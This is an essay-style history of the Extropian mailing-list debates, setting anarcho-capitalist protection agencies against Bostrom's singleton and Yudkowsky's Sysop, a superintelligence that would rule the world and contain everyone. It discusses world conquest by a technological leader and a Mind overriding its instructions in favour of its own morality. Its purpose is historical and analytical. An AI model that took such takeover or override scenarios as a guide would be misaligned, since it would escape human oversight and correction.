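# Anarcho-Capitalism and the Singleton in the Extropian Debates on Superintelligence

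## The Extropians and the case for a society without a state

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s, centred in California, with a magazine called *Extropy* and an email discussion list. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The Extropians hoped for indefinite lifespans, uploads (human minds copied into computers and run there) and superintelligence (minds that far outperform the best humans in practically every field). Many of them were also anarcho-capitalists, who believe that competing private firms should replace the state, including its police, courts and law. From 1998 some members of the list, chiefly the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that advanced technology would or should lead to a single power above all others, which Bostrom called a singleton.

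The philosopher Max More started the movement. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew some of the members, dates the first issue of *Extropy* to August or September 1988 and gives its print run as 50 copies. The mailing list followed in 1991, the first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. At first only members of Extropy Institute, the movement's organisation, and other paying subscribers could use the list. According to *List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (Burch, 1998), the list became free around 1995, and many people then joined who had never met the founders. Yudkowsky's circle later discussed superintelligence on a separate list, SL4.

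### Rothbard and Friedman

Anarcho-capitalism's two main theorists, both American, defend it on different grounds. Murray Rothbard argued from rights: each person owns his own body and whatever he has justly acquired, so nobody, including officials, may initiate force against another's person or property. In a December 1974 talk, *How Anarcho-Capitalism Would Work*, he answered the objection that private police and courts would just be the state again. He defined a state as an organization that takes its income by physical coercion and forces a monopoly of defence on everyone in its territory. A firm that sells protection to willing customers does neither. On Rothbard's view, a tax-funded monopoly of force is illegitimate however well it performs.

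David Friedman based his case on results. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), he asked what protection agencies (private firms selling defence and the enforcement of rights) would do if they had to keep their customers. In a passage that the Libertarian Institute quotes, he answered that firms would produce law for profit, as they produce books and bras. Each pair of agencies would agree in advance on a court that would settle disputes between their customers under its own law. Where customers wanted different laws, the agencies would bargain. Econlib (2008) reproduces his example of capital punishment. If its opponents feel more strongly than its supporters, the agencies agree to have no executions, and the agencies that wanted them get another concession in return.

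So the two men could disagree about what the law would be. Rothbard's courts would have to follow a fixed code built on non-aggression, while Friedman's would enforce whatever law sold. Friedman expected liberty to sell, because people will pay more to be left alone than anyone will pay to push them around. In the list post *Lorrey's Dreaded Psychoses*, Hal Finney (1997) pointed out that this might not hold if a large majority despises some liberty, for instance on religious grounds, because the market may then price it out of reach.

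### Why the agencies would not fight

The obvious worry is that armed firms will go to war with each other. Friedman's reply is about cost. Suppose Ann subscribes to one protection agency and Bob to another, and Ann accuses Bob of stealing goods worth 1,000 dollars. The agencies can fight, which costs each side 5,000 dollars, or go to an arbitrator, which costs each side 200. If we count the goods as a gain to the side that ends up with them, each agency faces these results:

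| | Wins | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fights | −4,000 | −5,000 |
| Arbitrates | +800 | −200 |

An agency that is certain to win the fight still does better to lose the arbitration.

The agencies also expect to meet again, so a standing agreement on a court saves them from haggling over every case. An agency that ignores a verdict gains at most 1,000 dollars and then faces 5,000-dollar fights with every firm that has stopped trusting it. It has to raise its fees to cover those costs, and its customers can leave for another provider, an option called exit. Customers can also use exit if their own agency turns on them, by hiring a rival to protect them from it.

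That remedy needs many competing agencies. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Friedman conceded that if only two or three agencies covered the whole United States, they might conspire. He guessed that there would be closer to 10,000, because he thought an agency with a million customers would be far above the efficient size.

The argument tacitly depends on the high cost of fighting, which the example sets at 5,000 dollars. Let *V* be the value of the disputed goods, *c* the cost of fighting, *a* the arbitration fee, and *q* and *p* an agency's chances of winning the fight and the arbitration. Fighting pays when *qV* − *c* is greater than *pV* − *a*, or equivalently when *c* < (*q* − *p*)*V* + *a*. For an agency that is sure to win a fight and has an even chance in arbitration, the threshold is 700 dollars, so it would keep the peace if fighting cost 5,000 dollars but not if it cost 500. The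 real threshold is higher than the example suggests, because an agency that destroys its rivals also wins their customers, who then have nowhere else to go. Friedman can reply that the other agencies would join forces against an aggressor, and Rothbard expected the same, as Econlib (2009) notes in summarising his chapter on private police. But this reply still assumes that no agency can beat all the others cheaply.

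Even if fighting stays expensive, the agencies might combine. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that agencies that can cooperate well enough to keep order may also cooperate well enough to become a state. Robert Nozick had argued that a single agency would come to dominate even without collusion. The economist Robin Hanson, who also posted to the Extropians list, proposed a compromise in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*. Customers would choose their law and their enforcers on a market, while a central government applied anti-trust rules to stop the agencies colluding. That might work, but it gives up the claim that the market can police itself.

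### Privately produced law in *Extropy*

More and his colleagues brought these ideas into the movement early. In *Order Without Orderers*, published in *Extropy*, More (1991) argued that the most complex orders, such as languages, markets and living things, have no designer. A central planner cannot run an economy because much of what producers know is tacit and they could not write it down for him. More concluded that transhumanists should leave self-modification to individual experiment and keep governments out of it. But he explicitly left open whether property rights need a state to maintain them, and referred readers to Friedman and to an essay by Tom W. Bell in the same issue.

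He had been bolder a year earlier in "Deep Anarchy", which he published under his former surname, O'Connor. There he mocked anarchists who joined political parties to abolish the state for never questioning whether the state existed in the form they imagined. A list member posting as "upgrade" (2000) recirculated the passage in *Deep Anarchy List Created*. More (2000), in *USA Political System*, confirmed that the essay was his and said he squirmed to read it and would now write it "differently and better".

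In *Privately Produced Law* (1991), Bell argued that a government could contract out its army, police and mint and still be a state, as long as it kept control of the law. He argued instead for privately produced, or polycentric, law, which competing agencies and arbitrators supply without a single legislature above them. Much of his case is historical. Among the Anglo-Saxons, groups of ten to twelve people guaranteed one another's good behaviour and paid the fines of any member whom a court found guilty. This gave them a reason to watch their members and expel habitual offenders, whom nobody else would then deal with.

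Bell's modern evidence was commercial arbitration. The American Arbitration Association alone took 52,520 cases in 1989, over 36 percent more than in 1980. Bell admitted that critics could use this evidence against him, since William Landes and Richard Posner had argued that private judges depend on state courts to back up their decisions. He answered them with the example of the law merchant, the customary law of medieval traders.

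Bell's own history ends in a way that weakens his case. English kings could tax, so they sold justice below cost, and they had far more force than any competitor. Henry II settled his quarrel with Archbishop Becket over the reach of church courts by having Becket killed. Bell told this as a story about the nature of states, but it also shows one supplier of law easily defeating the others. Raymond Van De Walker (1999), in *Liberty vs. Extropy*, argued on the list that governments that could tax raised larger armies than societies that could not, and conquered them. Lee Daniel Crocker (1997), in *Anarcho-Capitalism Stability*, had already offered a partial answer, which was that agencies would pool money for defence as a cost of doing business, and few people would ride free because anyone without an agency would be exposed to every other kind of harm. This addresses free riding but leaves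 open whether voluntary fees could ever match a hostile state's taxes.

### The list tries it out

For a while, the Extropians list was meant to run on privately produced law. Members could form or join groups with their own rules, and a member with a grievance complained to his group, which negotiated with the offender's. Harvey Newstrom (1999) recalled in *Improving the list* how this system broke down. When he announced his own group, Extropy Institute, which barely knew him, refused to recognise it. The institute then declared itself everyone's default group and required its approval for any new one. Newstrom called the result "anarchy controlled by a central authority" in a fuller account that a member posting as KPJ (1999) quoted.

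Tim May, an early member who had left in January 1994, remembered looser rules. In *Experiments on Mailing Lists* (1997), he described founding a justice system with himself as its only member, so that he wasn't bound by anyone else's. Under the legal code, a member who received three warnings for insults could lose his posting rights for one to three days. May thought the code had made things worse, and in *Extropians Justice* (1994) he blamed the charges and countercharges for dozens of quarrels.

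A mailing list is a weak test of a theory about police. Nobody's life was at stake, and members had little reason to care whether a verdict was sound. But the experiment failed where Friedman's argument is most vulnerable. Peter McCluskey (1999) observed that in 1993 or 1994 starting a new list was hard enough that people treated lists like territories and fought over how to run them instead of leaving. Leaving was hard, and the people who controlled the machines could override anyone. Burch's rules of August 1998 openly gave Extropy Institute the sole power to expel members.

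### How many were anarcho-capitalists?

Nobody took a census of the Extropians, and what survives from their list's early days is mostly reposts and memories. Newstrom wrote in June 1999 that those days "were not archived". This appalled Yudkowsky (1999), who compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria in *Nextropians*, a message he signed "Voting for Libertarians".

In November 1993 a member, Greg Downing, wrote that "we all pretty much agree" that government intervention is undesirable, and asked what Extropians planned to do about it. Tim May replied by reposting *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which predicts that encryption will leave governments unable to tax. Seven years later Goertzel wrote that the "vast majority" of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted the total or near-total abolition of government. That is the strongest statement on record, but it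 is an impression, since Goertzel knew only one Extropian well. "Near-total" also includes people who wanted to keep a small state, and they were the anarcho-capitalists' main opponents on the list.

By August 1999 the mood had shifted. In *Transhuman List Blatant Commentary*, a member who signed himself only as Mark (1999) wrote that he had joined when the list had an "explicit anarcho-capitalist bias", and he called the recent changes a wimp-out. He was a committed anarchist with a grievance, so his account is better evidence that the list had changed than of how much. Robert Bradbury (1999) replied that freedom was a noble idea, but not if it let "grey goo" (runaway self-copying nanomachines) consume everything.

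The official texts were milder than the membership's reputation. The Extropian Principles, as quoted in *Extropianism and Politics* (Donaghe, 1999), opposed authoritarian social control and favoured the rule of law and the decentralisation of power, which a believer in limited government could accept. Newstrom drew the same distinction in an October 2000 message quoted in *Are Extropians Libertarian?* (Molloy, 2000), writing that libertarianism might not be official policy, but that in the beginning people generally presented and discussed the Extropians as libertarians.

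A year later Russell Whitaker set up a list for "hardcore libertarians with extropian leanings" and named it "exi-liberty". More (2001) refused him the name because Extropy Institute did not sponsor the list, and objected to "exi-freedom" on the same ground. He wished Whitaker well and suggested "extropic-libertarians", so the refusal does not show that he had disowned his old politics. The list itself is more telling, because it shows that by 2001 the hardcore libertarians wanted somewhere else to talk.

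### The argument of March 1999

The fullest exchange on the merits came in March 1999, in the thread Donaghe had begun. Billy Brown had suggested ways to keep a government small. Mark, who had complained in August, preferred to get rid of government if it always grows into a monstrosity.

Brown (1999) answered by comparing how the two systems fail. He argued that a limited constitutional republic decays slowly and might resemble modern America after a few hundred years. When a market in protection fails, it leaves plain anarchy, in which armed groups fight for control within a few years and anything could follow. Since the two systems would offer much the same freedom while they worked, he saw little reason to take the larger risk.

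Mark replied that anarcho-capitalism has no likely failure mode. He cited Friedman's argument that a market in protection has negative feedback, which corrects any drift from its stable state, while a government has positive feedback, because each power it takes makes the next easier to take. Mark said this appealed to him as an engineer. Brown did not think game theory could predict the behaviour of a whole society, and said that if the market mechanisms failed, there was "simply nothing left to back them up". Brown added that an armed population would not help, since frightened neighbours band together for defence and their bands turn into small governments.

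Crocker (1999) asked in return what backs up a state when its own restraints fail. He could think only of juries that refuse to convict and of armed rebellion. Finney (1999) objected that both had often served the majority's violence: juries in the Old South had acquitted white men of crimes against black people, and the largest American rebellion was fought largely to preserve slavery. Brown offered a better candidate, the separation of powers, under which parts of the government with competing interests check one another. This is a fair answer, but it brings the sides closer than Brown allowed, because such a constitution also depends on several centres of power, none of which can overwhelm the others.

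Brown also complained about the paperwork. Customers would sign contracts with agencies, agencies would sign contracts with one another, and further contracts would govern the enforcement of the first ones, until buying chewing gum meant reading a thousand pages of legal text, he argued. He thought transhumans might cope. He was not very worried about long-term stability, because he expected a well-designed republic to last for centuries and superintelligence to arrive long before it failed.

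Mark thought technology would settle the matter sooner, and against the state. If a 10,000-dollar missile has an even chance of destroying a 20-million-dollar tank, the defender spends about a thousandth of what the attacker loses. If the defender has half a dozen nuclear weapons, conquest stops making sense, because, as Mark put it, "you cannot coerce nuclear-armed individuals". Brown doubted the trend because he saw sensors improving much faster than weapons. A more basic difficulty is that if nobody can coerce a man with a nuclear weapon, a protection agency can't either, so it can't make him accept a verdict or pay damages. Deterrence might restrain him if he wants to live and his victims can tell who attacked them.

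Mark allowed one exception to his forecast, which was that a government could survive such weapons if it became a "Borganism", a hive-like society with complete control over every member. He meant this as a reason to give up on government. Brown replied that if government was doomed, and removing it did nothing about the weapons, then all of society was doomed.

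## The argument that one superintelligence must stand above all others

Brown and Mark both assumed that many people would end up with terrible weapons. Other members of the list expected that whoever got far enough ahead first would stop everyone else from catching up. Dan Clemmensen (May 1998) argued in *Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans* that a superintelligence would most likely begin as one human working closely with a computer. He thought the computer half could improve so fast that the pair would take over the world before a second superintelligence existed. Clemmensen admitted that guesses ranged widely and that he had picked the end of the range where a single winner emerges suddenly.

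The idea of leaving police work to machines was older. Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology Glossary N* credits Mark S. Miller with the word "nanarchy", which means automatic law enforcement by nanomachines or robots without human control. *Extropy* ran a forum on nanarchy, with Hanson and Finney among the contributors. In July 1997 the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg listed nanarchy in *Goo Hue* as a possible use of "blue goo", nanomachines that protect people against destructive ones. When the list was arguing about Yudkowsky's plans in 2001, Sandberg said the *Extropy* article had already discussed much of the question.

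### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom (1998) gave this single power the name "singleton". In *List of Zone Barriers*, on 8 September 1998, he defined it as "a power which does not face any external competition", constrained only by physical nature and by standards it sets itself. His singleton thesis was that a permanent one would form "in the non-distant future". This was a year and a half before Yudkowsky's posts of March 2000 about a ruling superintelligence. In November 1998, Bostrom told the list that he was still looking for a really good definition.

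The version that people usually cite came much later. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, which a journal published in 2006, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency would have two powers:

- It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
- It could exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

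The 1998 definition covers only external rivals, so a power that had none but had a rebellion developing at home would satisfy it and fail the later definition. Bostrom also weakened the forecast by dropping "permanent" and "non-distant". The 2005 singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton.

Neither definition requires a single mind. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and could even choose to run a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside itself. His later examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and an upload that has taken over the world. A moral code could also qualify if everyone followed it and it coordinated behaviour across society. But a world government on Earth would not count if independent space colonies were within reach.

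### What a singleton could solve

According to Bostrom, these arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts in its own interest and everyone ends up worse off. He named four such problems that might be unsolvable while many independent agencies share the top level.

Bostrom thought a singleton could help avoid several dangers. One is an arms race, especially with nanotechnological weapons, which would be expensive even if the weapons were never used. Another is extreme inequality, where one state, group or person gets a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. That winner might also become a singleton, but Bostrom thought one created before anyone had such a lead could share the benefits more fairly. He also worried that evolution could favor traits that help people or machines multiply but that nobody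 values. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

Bostrom took the remaining problem, a race to colonise space, from Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In Hanson's model, "seeds" travel to stars, grow into colonies and launch new seeds towards stars further out. Colonists can choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch and how fast to send them. Suppose one lineage builds a pleasant civilisation at every stop and advances ten light years per century, while another strips each star for fuel and advances eleven. After a thousand centuries the second lineage is a thousand light years ahead and has reached the new stars first. So even if most colonists prefer the gentler life, the ones at the frontier will be those whose strategy sustains the highest average speed.

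Hanson's summary for the list applied only if nobody could enforce property rights in unsettled stars. It is hard to see how protection agencies could enforce such rights. A rule giving each star to its first settler would still leave colonists racing to arrive first. To enforce any other rule, an agency would have to catch the colonists, and it could not catch the fastest. Hanson (2008) later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom had drawn the connection in November 1998, when he told the list that Hanson's race was incompatible with the singleton hypothesis because it would waste resources globally.

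### Why Bostrom expected one

Bostrom thought the singleton hypothesis "more likely true than not". He first argued from history, projecting forward the trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and then international bodies. This is his weakest reason, because several empires also broke up into many more independent states in the twentieth century.

Bostrom's better argument is about technology. Surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and artificial intelligence could all help a single agency to rule. An agency with a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its lead to keep others from catching up, especially in fields that matter for its security. If the same tools let it suppress every internal challenge, it might last forever. But Bostrom thought that cryptography, which May had hoped would deprive governments of tax revenue, might make it harder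 to form singletons that rely on strong central control.

Bostrom also thought support for a singleton could grow if the four problems became more pressing and only a singleton could solve them. This could happen gradually, or quickly after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, but neither became anything like a singleton. They are evidence that a catastrophe can make states want to coordinate, not that it makes them surrender their independence. He also acknowledged that "enlightened resistance" might prevent a singleton if the costs, chiefly the risk of getting a bad one, outweighed the benefits.

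### Yudkowsky's Sysop

Yudkowsky's argument was more urgent and concerned war. In *Principle of Nonsuppression* (September 1999), he defended his view that if the nanotechnology company Zyvex succeeded, it should immediately conquer the world so that nobody else could get the technology. Otherwise, he thought, a bad guy would eventually get some new weapon first. A member posting as Mark objected to "control freaks" and named Yudkowsky and another member, D. den Otter, as the worst.

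Six months later, den Otter and Yudkowsky no longer agreed. Den Otter wanted to gather a group of people who would all upload at the same time and then enhance themselves, using only "dumb" computers. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied on 12 March that they should instead support a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. This superintelligence would offer everyone the chance to upload and improve themselves, but prevent them from harming each other. The simplest way to do this would be to let them act on the physical world only through its interface, much as a program reaches a disk or a printer only through the operating system. Yudkowsky later called this forecast the Sysop Scenario. He accepted that it might sound constricting but doubted that it would feel so, because people could do anything that did not violate another person's rights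 as easily as if they were the Sysop themselves.

The argument for a single superintelligence begins with den Otter's own plan. Suppose a thousand people upload, grow into superintelligences (which the list also called Minds or Powers) on separate hardware, and move out into space. They would all be safe if defence had an absolute advantage over attack, but Yudkowsky thought such an advantage "extraordinarily unlikely" given the historical trend. If attack had the advantage, they would fight until one of them owned everything. They would therefore want a peace treaty, but they could not trust a human judge, or one another, to enforce it. They would have to build a machine to keep the peace and share out the resources, so they might as well have built the Sysop in the first place.

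Den Otter and another member, sayke, suggested two alternatives, mutually assured destruction and escape. Under mutually assured destruction, nobody attacks because the victim can always strike back. Yudkowsky answered that this would fail for both nanotechnology and Powers, because a first strike might leave nobody able to retaliate and he saw no balancing factors at such extremes. As for escape, sayke jokingly called dibs on Alpha Centauri. Yudkowsky thought distance might protect people from nanotechnology, but that even "Andromeda wouldn't be far enough" to escape a hostile Power.

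Friedman's agencies keep the peace only if no agency can defeat all the others without heavy losses. According to this argument, that condition does not hold among superintelligences. If a first strike is decisive and the attacker loses little, the attacker gains everything and never faces the loser again.

The Sysop must also be able to contain the people inside it. Yudkowsky claimed that offence may beat defence in physical reality "but not in software". In his post of 18 March, he argued that human programmers leave holes because they make mistakes, but a superintelligence that knew all the laws of physics should be able to write a system that even a bigger Power could not break. He gave no proof beyond saying that the problem is finite. If he was wrong, the thousand rivals would resume their war inside the Sysop.

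### Den Otter's objections

In his post of 13 March, Den Otter first replied by asking "Who monitors the Sysop?" He argued that a machine that grew out of a human design could have flaws, which might eventually turn it into anything, with nobody left to stop it. He compared the Sysop to a government chip that monitors and corrects everyone's behaviour, and guessed that most of the list would hate the idea. Yudkowsky agreed that humans could not run such a system, because they evolved to be corruptible. He thought an AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after women.

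Den Otter's worry went beyond corruption. He explained two days later that the machine might drop its original instructions altogether, through a glitch or some process that nobody yet understands, and would then no longer aim to protect humans. In his best answer, on 26 March, Yudkowsky argued that a mind adopts new goals only if doing so serves its present ones, so a Sysop that wants to protect people has no reason to become one that doesn't. This covers deliberate changes but not accidents, and he conceded that a badly designed goal system could fail. Den Otter had good reason not to be reassured, because Yudkowsky also believed that a Mind might discover an objective morality that would override its instructions, and said he would welcome this.

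Den Otter had also suggested, on 18 March, building three to ten independent Sysops that would act only on a majority vote, like the computers on the Space Shuttle. Yudkowsky replied on 26 March that several minds with the same architecture were "just asking for trouble", and that a designer who wanted redundancy should build it into a single mind.

Den Otter did better on deterrence. If the threat of mutual destruction can restrain "tribes of highly irrational monkeys", he wrote on 24 March, it should restrain highly rational Powers. They would see how bad their odds were in a general war and make a deal. He would rather fight a thousand equals than one vastly superior Power.

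Yudkowsky now conceded that a stable stand-off among Powers was physically plausible, and put its chances at 20 to 40 percent, but he argued that the rivals would never get that far. Each improvement to a mind would make the next one easier, so a small lead would grow quickly, and the first person able to rewrite his own mind would see the need to build a Sysop before anyone else did. Den Otter's plan required a thousand people to stay equally capable as they improved themselves, with nobody able to strike first at any point. This argument is stronger than the one about attack and defence, because a runaway lead produces a single winner even if equals could have deterred one another. But it depends on how fast minds can improve themselves, and neither man had any evidence about that.

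### The bet in numbers

On 14 March Yudkowsky reduced the choice to two boxes and wrote that everything else was irrelevant. Box A, the Sysop, gives a 30 percent chance of survival. Box B, uploading without a Sysop, gives each of a thousand rivals a 0.1 percent chance.

When den Otter asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky said that 0.1 percent followed from symmetry and that he had pulled the 30 percent "out of thin air". Den Otter pointed out that the second figure could then be anything, including less than 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky retreated to a range of 10 to 70 percent, arguing that anyone who gave a lower figure would be claiming knowledge that nobody had. Den Otter accepted the range as reasonable, if optimistic. He conceded too quickly, because claiming that the chance is at least 10 percent also requires knowledge.

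If only survival matters, the Sysop is the better bet, because it offers a 0.3 chance of survival and the fight in box B offers 0.001. But the winner of the fight also gets all the resources, while the Sysop gives each person a thousandth of them. If a thousandth of the resources has a value of 1 and all of them have a value of *k*, the Sysop is worth 0.3 × 1 and the fight is worth 0.001 × *k*, so the Sysop is the better bet only if *k* is below 300. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass, but this shows only that *k* is below 1,000, not that it is below 300.

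His own later figures make the share much smaller. On 18 March he gave each person under a Sysop about 10^47 particles to compute with, against 10^56 for an outright winner, which makes the share a billionth. The table gives *k* for both shares, and the better bet at 30 percent against 0.1 percent:

| How a person values resources | Share of a thousandth | Share of a billionth |
|---|---|---|
| Only survival counts | 1: Sysop | 1: Sysop |
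| By the square root of the amount | about 32: Sysop | about 31,600: fight |
| In proportion to the amount | 1,000: fight | 1,000,000,000: fight |

A billionth is roughly what each person would get if the Sysop divided the solar system among the six billion people then alive, whereas the 0.1 percent chance of winning is based on only a thousand rivals. Yudkowsky also allowed that the chance might be far below 0.1 percent. If it were under about one in 105,000, someone who values resources by their square root would prefer the Sysop again. He later said that differences in greed were too small to matter, and the first row of the table applies to anyone who agrees.

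The bet also assumes that the rivals are equal. Someone with a lead has better odds than 0.1 percent, and if his chance of winning is 1 percent, the Sysop is the better bet only when *k* is below 30. Under the square-root valuation of a thousandth share, *k* is about 32, so even that valuation narrowly favours the fight. The argument is therefore least persuasive to the people in front, who are also the most able to ignore it.

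It also assumes that a fight leaves one survivor and that no truce lasts. If a truce would give each rival the same thousandth that the Sysop would, then on the square-root valuation den Otter's plan becomes the better bet once the chance of a lasting truce passes about 28 percent. Yudkowsky conceded a chance of 20 to 40 percent, but only if the rivals first reached that point together. Even at 40 percent, they would have to do so about seven times in ten for den Otter's plan to be the better bet. Yudkowsky thought this wildly unlikely, and his case for the Sysop depends on his being right.

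### A prediction about a friendly machine

In March 2000 Yudkowsky wrote about the Sysop as something to build, with instructions to protect people. A year later, in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) described it differently when a member asked what would happen if the Sysop went wrong after an immense stretch of time. He replied that nobody would program a Sysop as such. The aim was to build Friendly AI, his name for a superintelligence whose goals are reliably good for people, and a Sysop was a Friendly AI that had decided that acting as a Sysop served people best. The Sysop Scenario was his prediction of what a Friendly AI would choose, given his own picture of the world. If a Sysop proved unnecessary, he expected the Friendly AI to notice and never become one.

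Letting a single machine decide whether everyone else needs a Sysop answers the complaint that Yudkowsky wanted to fix one form of government forever. But power would still rest with that machine, which could hardly make the choice for the whole world unless it was already strong enough to impose it.

Yudkowsky's colleague Brian Atkins defended the scenario on the list in August 2001, saying that it rested on volition and that nobody inside it would have to live a libertarian life or any other kind. But the name had become a liability, and he told Sandberg that they had removed nearly all references to it from their website months earlier. The new term was "Transition Guide".

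## The argument that power should stay divided

When Atkins defended the Sysop in August 2001, he asked the list, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?" He argued that a single "Blight", named after a hostile superintelligence in a Vernor Vinge novel, would be enough to wipe everyone out, and he expected the danger to grow as people became transhuman. A member posting as "Reason" answered that people would go on as they do now, constantly protecting themselves from others they can't trust, only with more sophisticated technology. Atkins replied that minds would change as well as technology. He argued that the smartest person could always invent something that nobody else could defend against, so divided power would be unstable unless everyone somehow reached the same permanent level.

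Sandberg had already given a "Groupthink warning" when Atkins called the scenario "pretty well accepted", saying that the people who accepted it were a very small group who spent much of their time talking to each other. In *Sysops and enlightened despots*, Sandberg (2001) then rejected the terms of the question. He wrote, "Stable states are dead states", and proposed a society that never settles down, in which disasters happen but countermeasures also emerge. He gave several reasons to doubt that a Sysop could do better, and Atkins replied the same day.

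### Threats that nobody can recognise in advance

Sandberg expected some threats to be undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computation could establish whether they were dangerous. Alan Turing proved a result of this kind in 1936, when he showed that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. If some technologies are like this, a Sysop must either forbid everything it can't check, which confines people to a small part of what they might become, or let some risks through.

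Atkins asked for an example. He thought the Sysop could simulate anything it ran into and see what it did, unless the thing was "bigger" than the Sysop itself. But simulating a device for a year only shows what it does in that year. Atkins is right in principle about finite machines, because they must eventually stop or repeat, and a large enough observer could simulate one until it did. In practice this may take far too long, since a device with only 300 bits of memory has about 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

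Yudkowsky's comparison with an operating system suggests a better reply. An operating system can refuse a program's request to erase someone's files without predicting whether the program will ever make it. A Sysop that controlled every physical action could do the same, as long as it could recognise the harm at the moment of the act. That would stop a missile, but it might not stop a self-copying machine that becomes dangerous after a thousand generations of harmless ones. Sandberg's premise therefore still holds for slow and unfamiliar dangers, but it doesn't show that the Sysop is useless. Atkins later said that a Sysop would be worth having even if it prevented only 10 percent of the bad things.

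### How much the watcher must know

Sandberg compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, a ruler with absolute power and good intentions. Such a ruler needs accurate information about what everybody wants, and no human ruler can get it. More had made a similar argument against central planners in 1991. Reason thought the Sysop sounded like socialist planning, but conceded that planning might work with enough processing power.

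Sandberg did not think processing power would help, because a superintelligent ruler would have to handle about as much information as the whole society it watched. It would then be a large part of that society and would need watching too. Whenever anything else became more complex, the ruler would have to grow to keep ahead. So either it would hold back everyone's growth, or society would end up inside a system that used most of its resources to monitor itself.

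Atkins thought the Sysop's overhead would be modest. It would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex entity it watched. It would study each new thing once, keep the "recipe", and send copies of itself to new places as society spread. He compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which rules certain things out without limiting what develops on top of it, and compared its overhead to that of electricity or government.

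The disagreement is over *r*, the computing needed to watch a system as a fraction of the computing that the system does. If the Sysop also has to watch itself, it uses exactly the fraction *r* of all computing. Sandberg's prediction that monitoring would consume most of society's resources therefore holds only if *r* is above one half. Ordinary operating systems use much less than that because they check only the requests that programs make. This favours Atkins, at least for harms that a request reveals.

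But Atkins underestimated how clever the Sysop would have to be. Jim Fehlinger had pointed out in March 2001 that it must be able to out-think any combination of its clients, or they could conspire against it. A million minds working together may be much harder to predict than the cleverest of them. Atkins wanted a Sysop partly because groups might gang up on an individual, but he left such groups out when he estimated its size. So the Sysop would have to match the largest conspiracy that could form, though perhaps not the whole of society.

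### Dispersal and countermeasures

Sandberg also worried that a Sysop might run into something lethal while looking for threats, and that everyone might then die because it had denied them the dispersal and freedom that could have saved some. Atkins answered that the Sysop would warn everyone it could, and that it could give up the scenario if a better arrangement turned up. He also pictured it "hitching along" in people's spaceships, so they wouldn't have to stay in one place. Yudkowsky had said in March that people could leave in a lifeboat if the scheme collapsed.

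These answers assume that the Sysop notices the disaster in time and can still communicate. If the Sysop is faulty, every ship carrying a copy of it has the same fault, so separating the ships doesn't spread the risk.

How much dispersal helps depends on whether disasters spread. Suppose each of ten settlements has a 5 percent chance of producing a disaster. If every disaster stays where it starts, the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten trillion. If any one disaster destroys everybody, the chance is 40 percent. A Sysop that prevents all of these disasters but has a 5 percent chance of failing everywhere is far worse than dispersal in the first case and better in the second. Yudkowsky thought that even another galaxy would not be far enough from a hostile Power. Sandberg called it "debatable" that any technology would be so instantly and thoroughly devastating, but he gave no argument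 that disasters would stay local.

Sandberg's hope for countermeasures has a similar weakness. He wanted a society in a "self-organised critical state", a term from physics. The usual example is a pile of sand to which someone keeps adding grains. The pile keeps its general shape through slides of every size. Most are small, but occasionally one crosses the whole pile. This fits Sandberg's idea that many small failures keep a society adapting, but it also allows for a failure as large as the society itself, which would leave nobody to develop a countermeasure. Sandberg admitted that his sketch was messy and hard to analyse, and thought people too easily preferred solutions that were simple to state.

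Atkins replied that surviving the nuclear age so far did not mean that six billion people with far greater powers would survive. He thought the burden of proof lay as much on Sandberg as on him. He also said he would object to a catastrophe that killed only 100,000 people. That objection is reasonable, but it undermines his original question, because a world with occasional disasters of that size has neither a Sysop nor total death. He was now arguing that this third possibility was worse than a Sysop, which is a much weaker claim than saying that no third possibility existed.

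### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

Four months later Yudkowsky told the Extropians to "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." He dropped it because he could not explain it to a substantial minority of people, including "Extropian Elders", who kept picturing the Sysop as a tribal chief. He still stood by the reasoning. In a post to SL4 that he copied to the Extropians the same day, 6 December 2001, he argued that a nonhuman mind with no wish to boss people around could be as solid a safeguard as a law of physics. If transhumans did turn out to be a danger to each other, he wrote, "we know what to do about it".

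The next day Atkins defended the idea on SL4 against Jeff Bone. Atkins said the purpose of a Sysop was to create "the most perfect universe possible" within physical law, not to provide perfect safety. Bone replied that this was "underdefined", and perhaps impossible to define in a way everyone would accept. He thought "safe" was a subjective judgement too, so it might be dangerous to ask a Power to provide safety. He argued that more safety always meant less liberty, and pointed to what fear was already doing to civil liberties three months after the attacks of 11 September.

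Bone also found the promise of Friendliness circular. Atkins had said that an AI that stayed Friendly would not develop into something "not worth the risks". But if an AI that developed that way would by definition no longer be Friendly, the promise doesn't help anyone judge how likely that outcome is.

But Bone was not really defending divided power. He considered a takeover by some Power "unavoidable, really" and called Yudkowsky and Atkins's project "the best shot we've got today". One of his biggest fears was that security worries would override progress. His criticism is strongest against a machine that tries to perfect the universe. It has less force against one that only stops people from attacking each other, because people agree much more about what counts as an attack than about what would be perfect.

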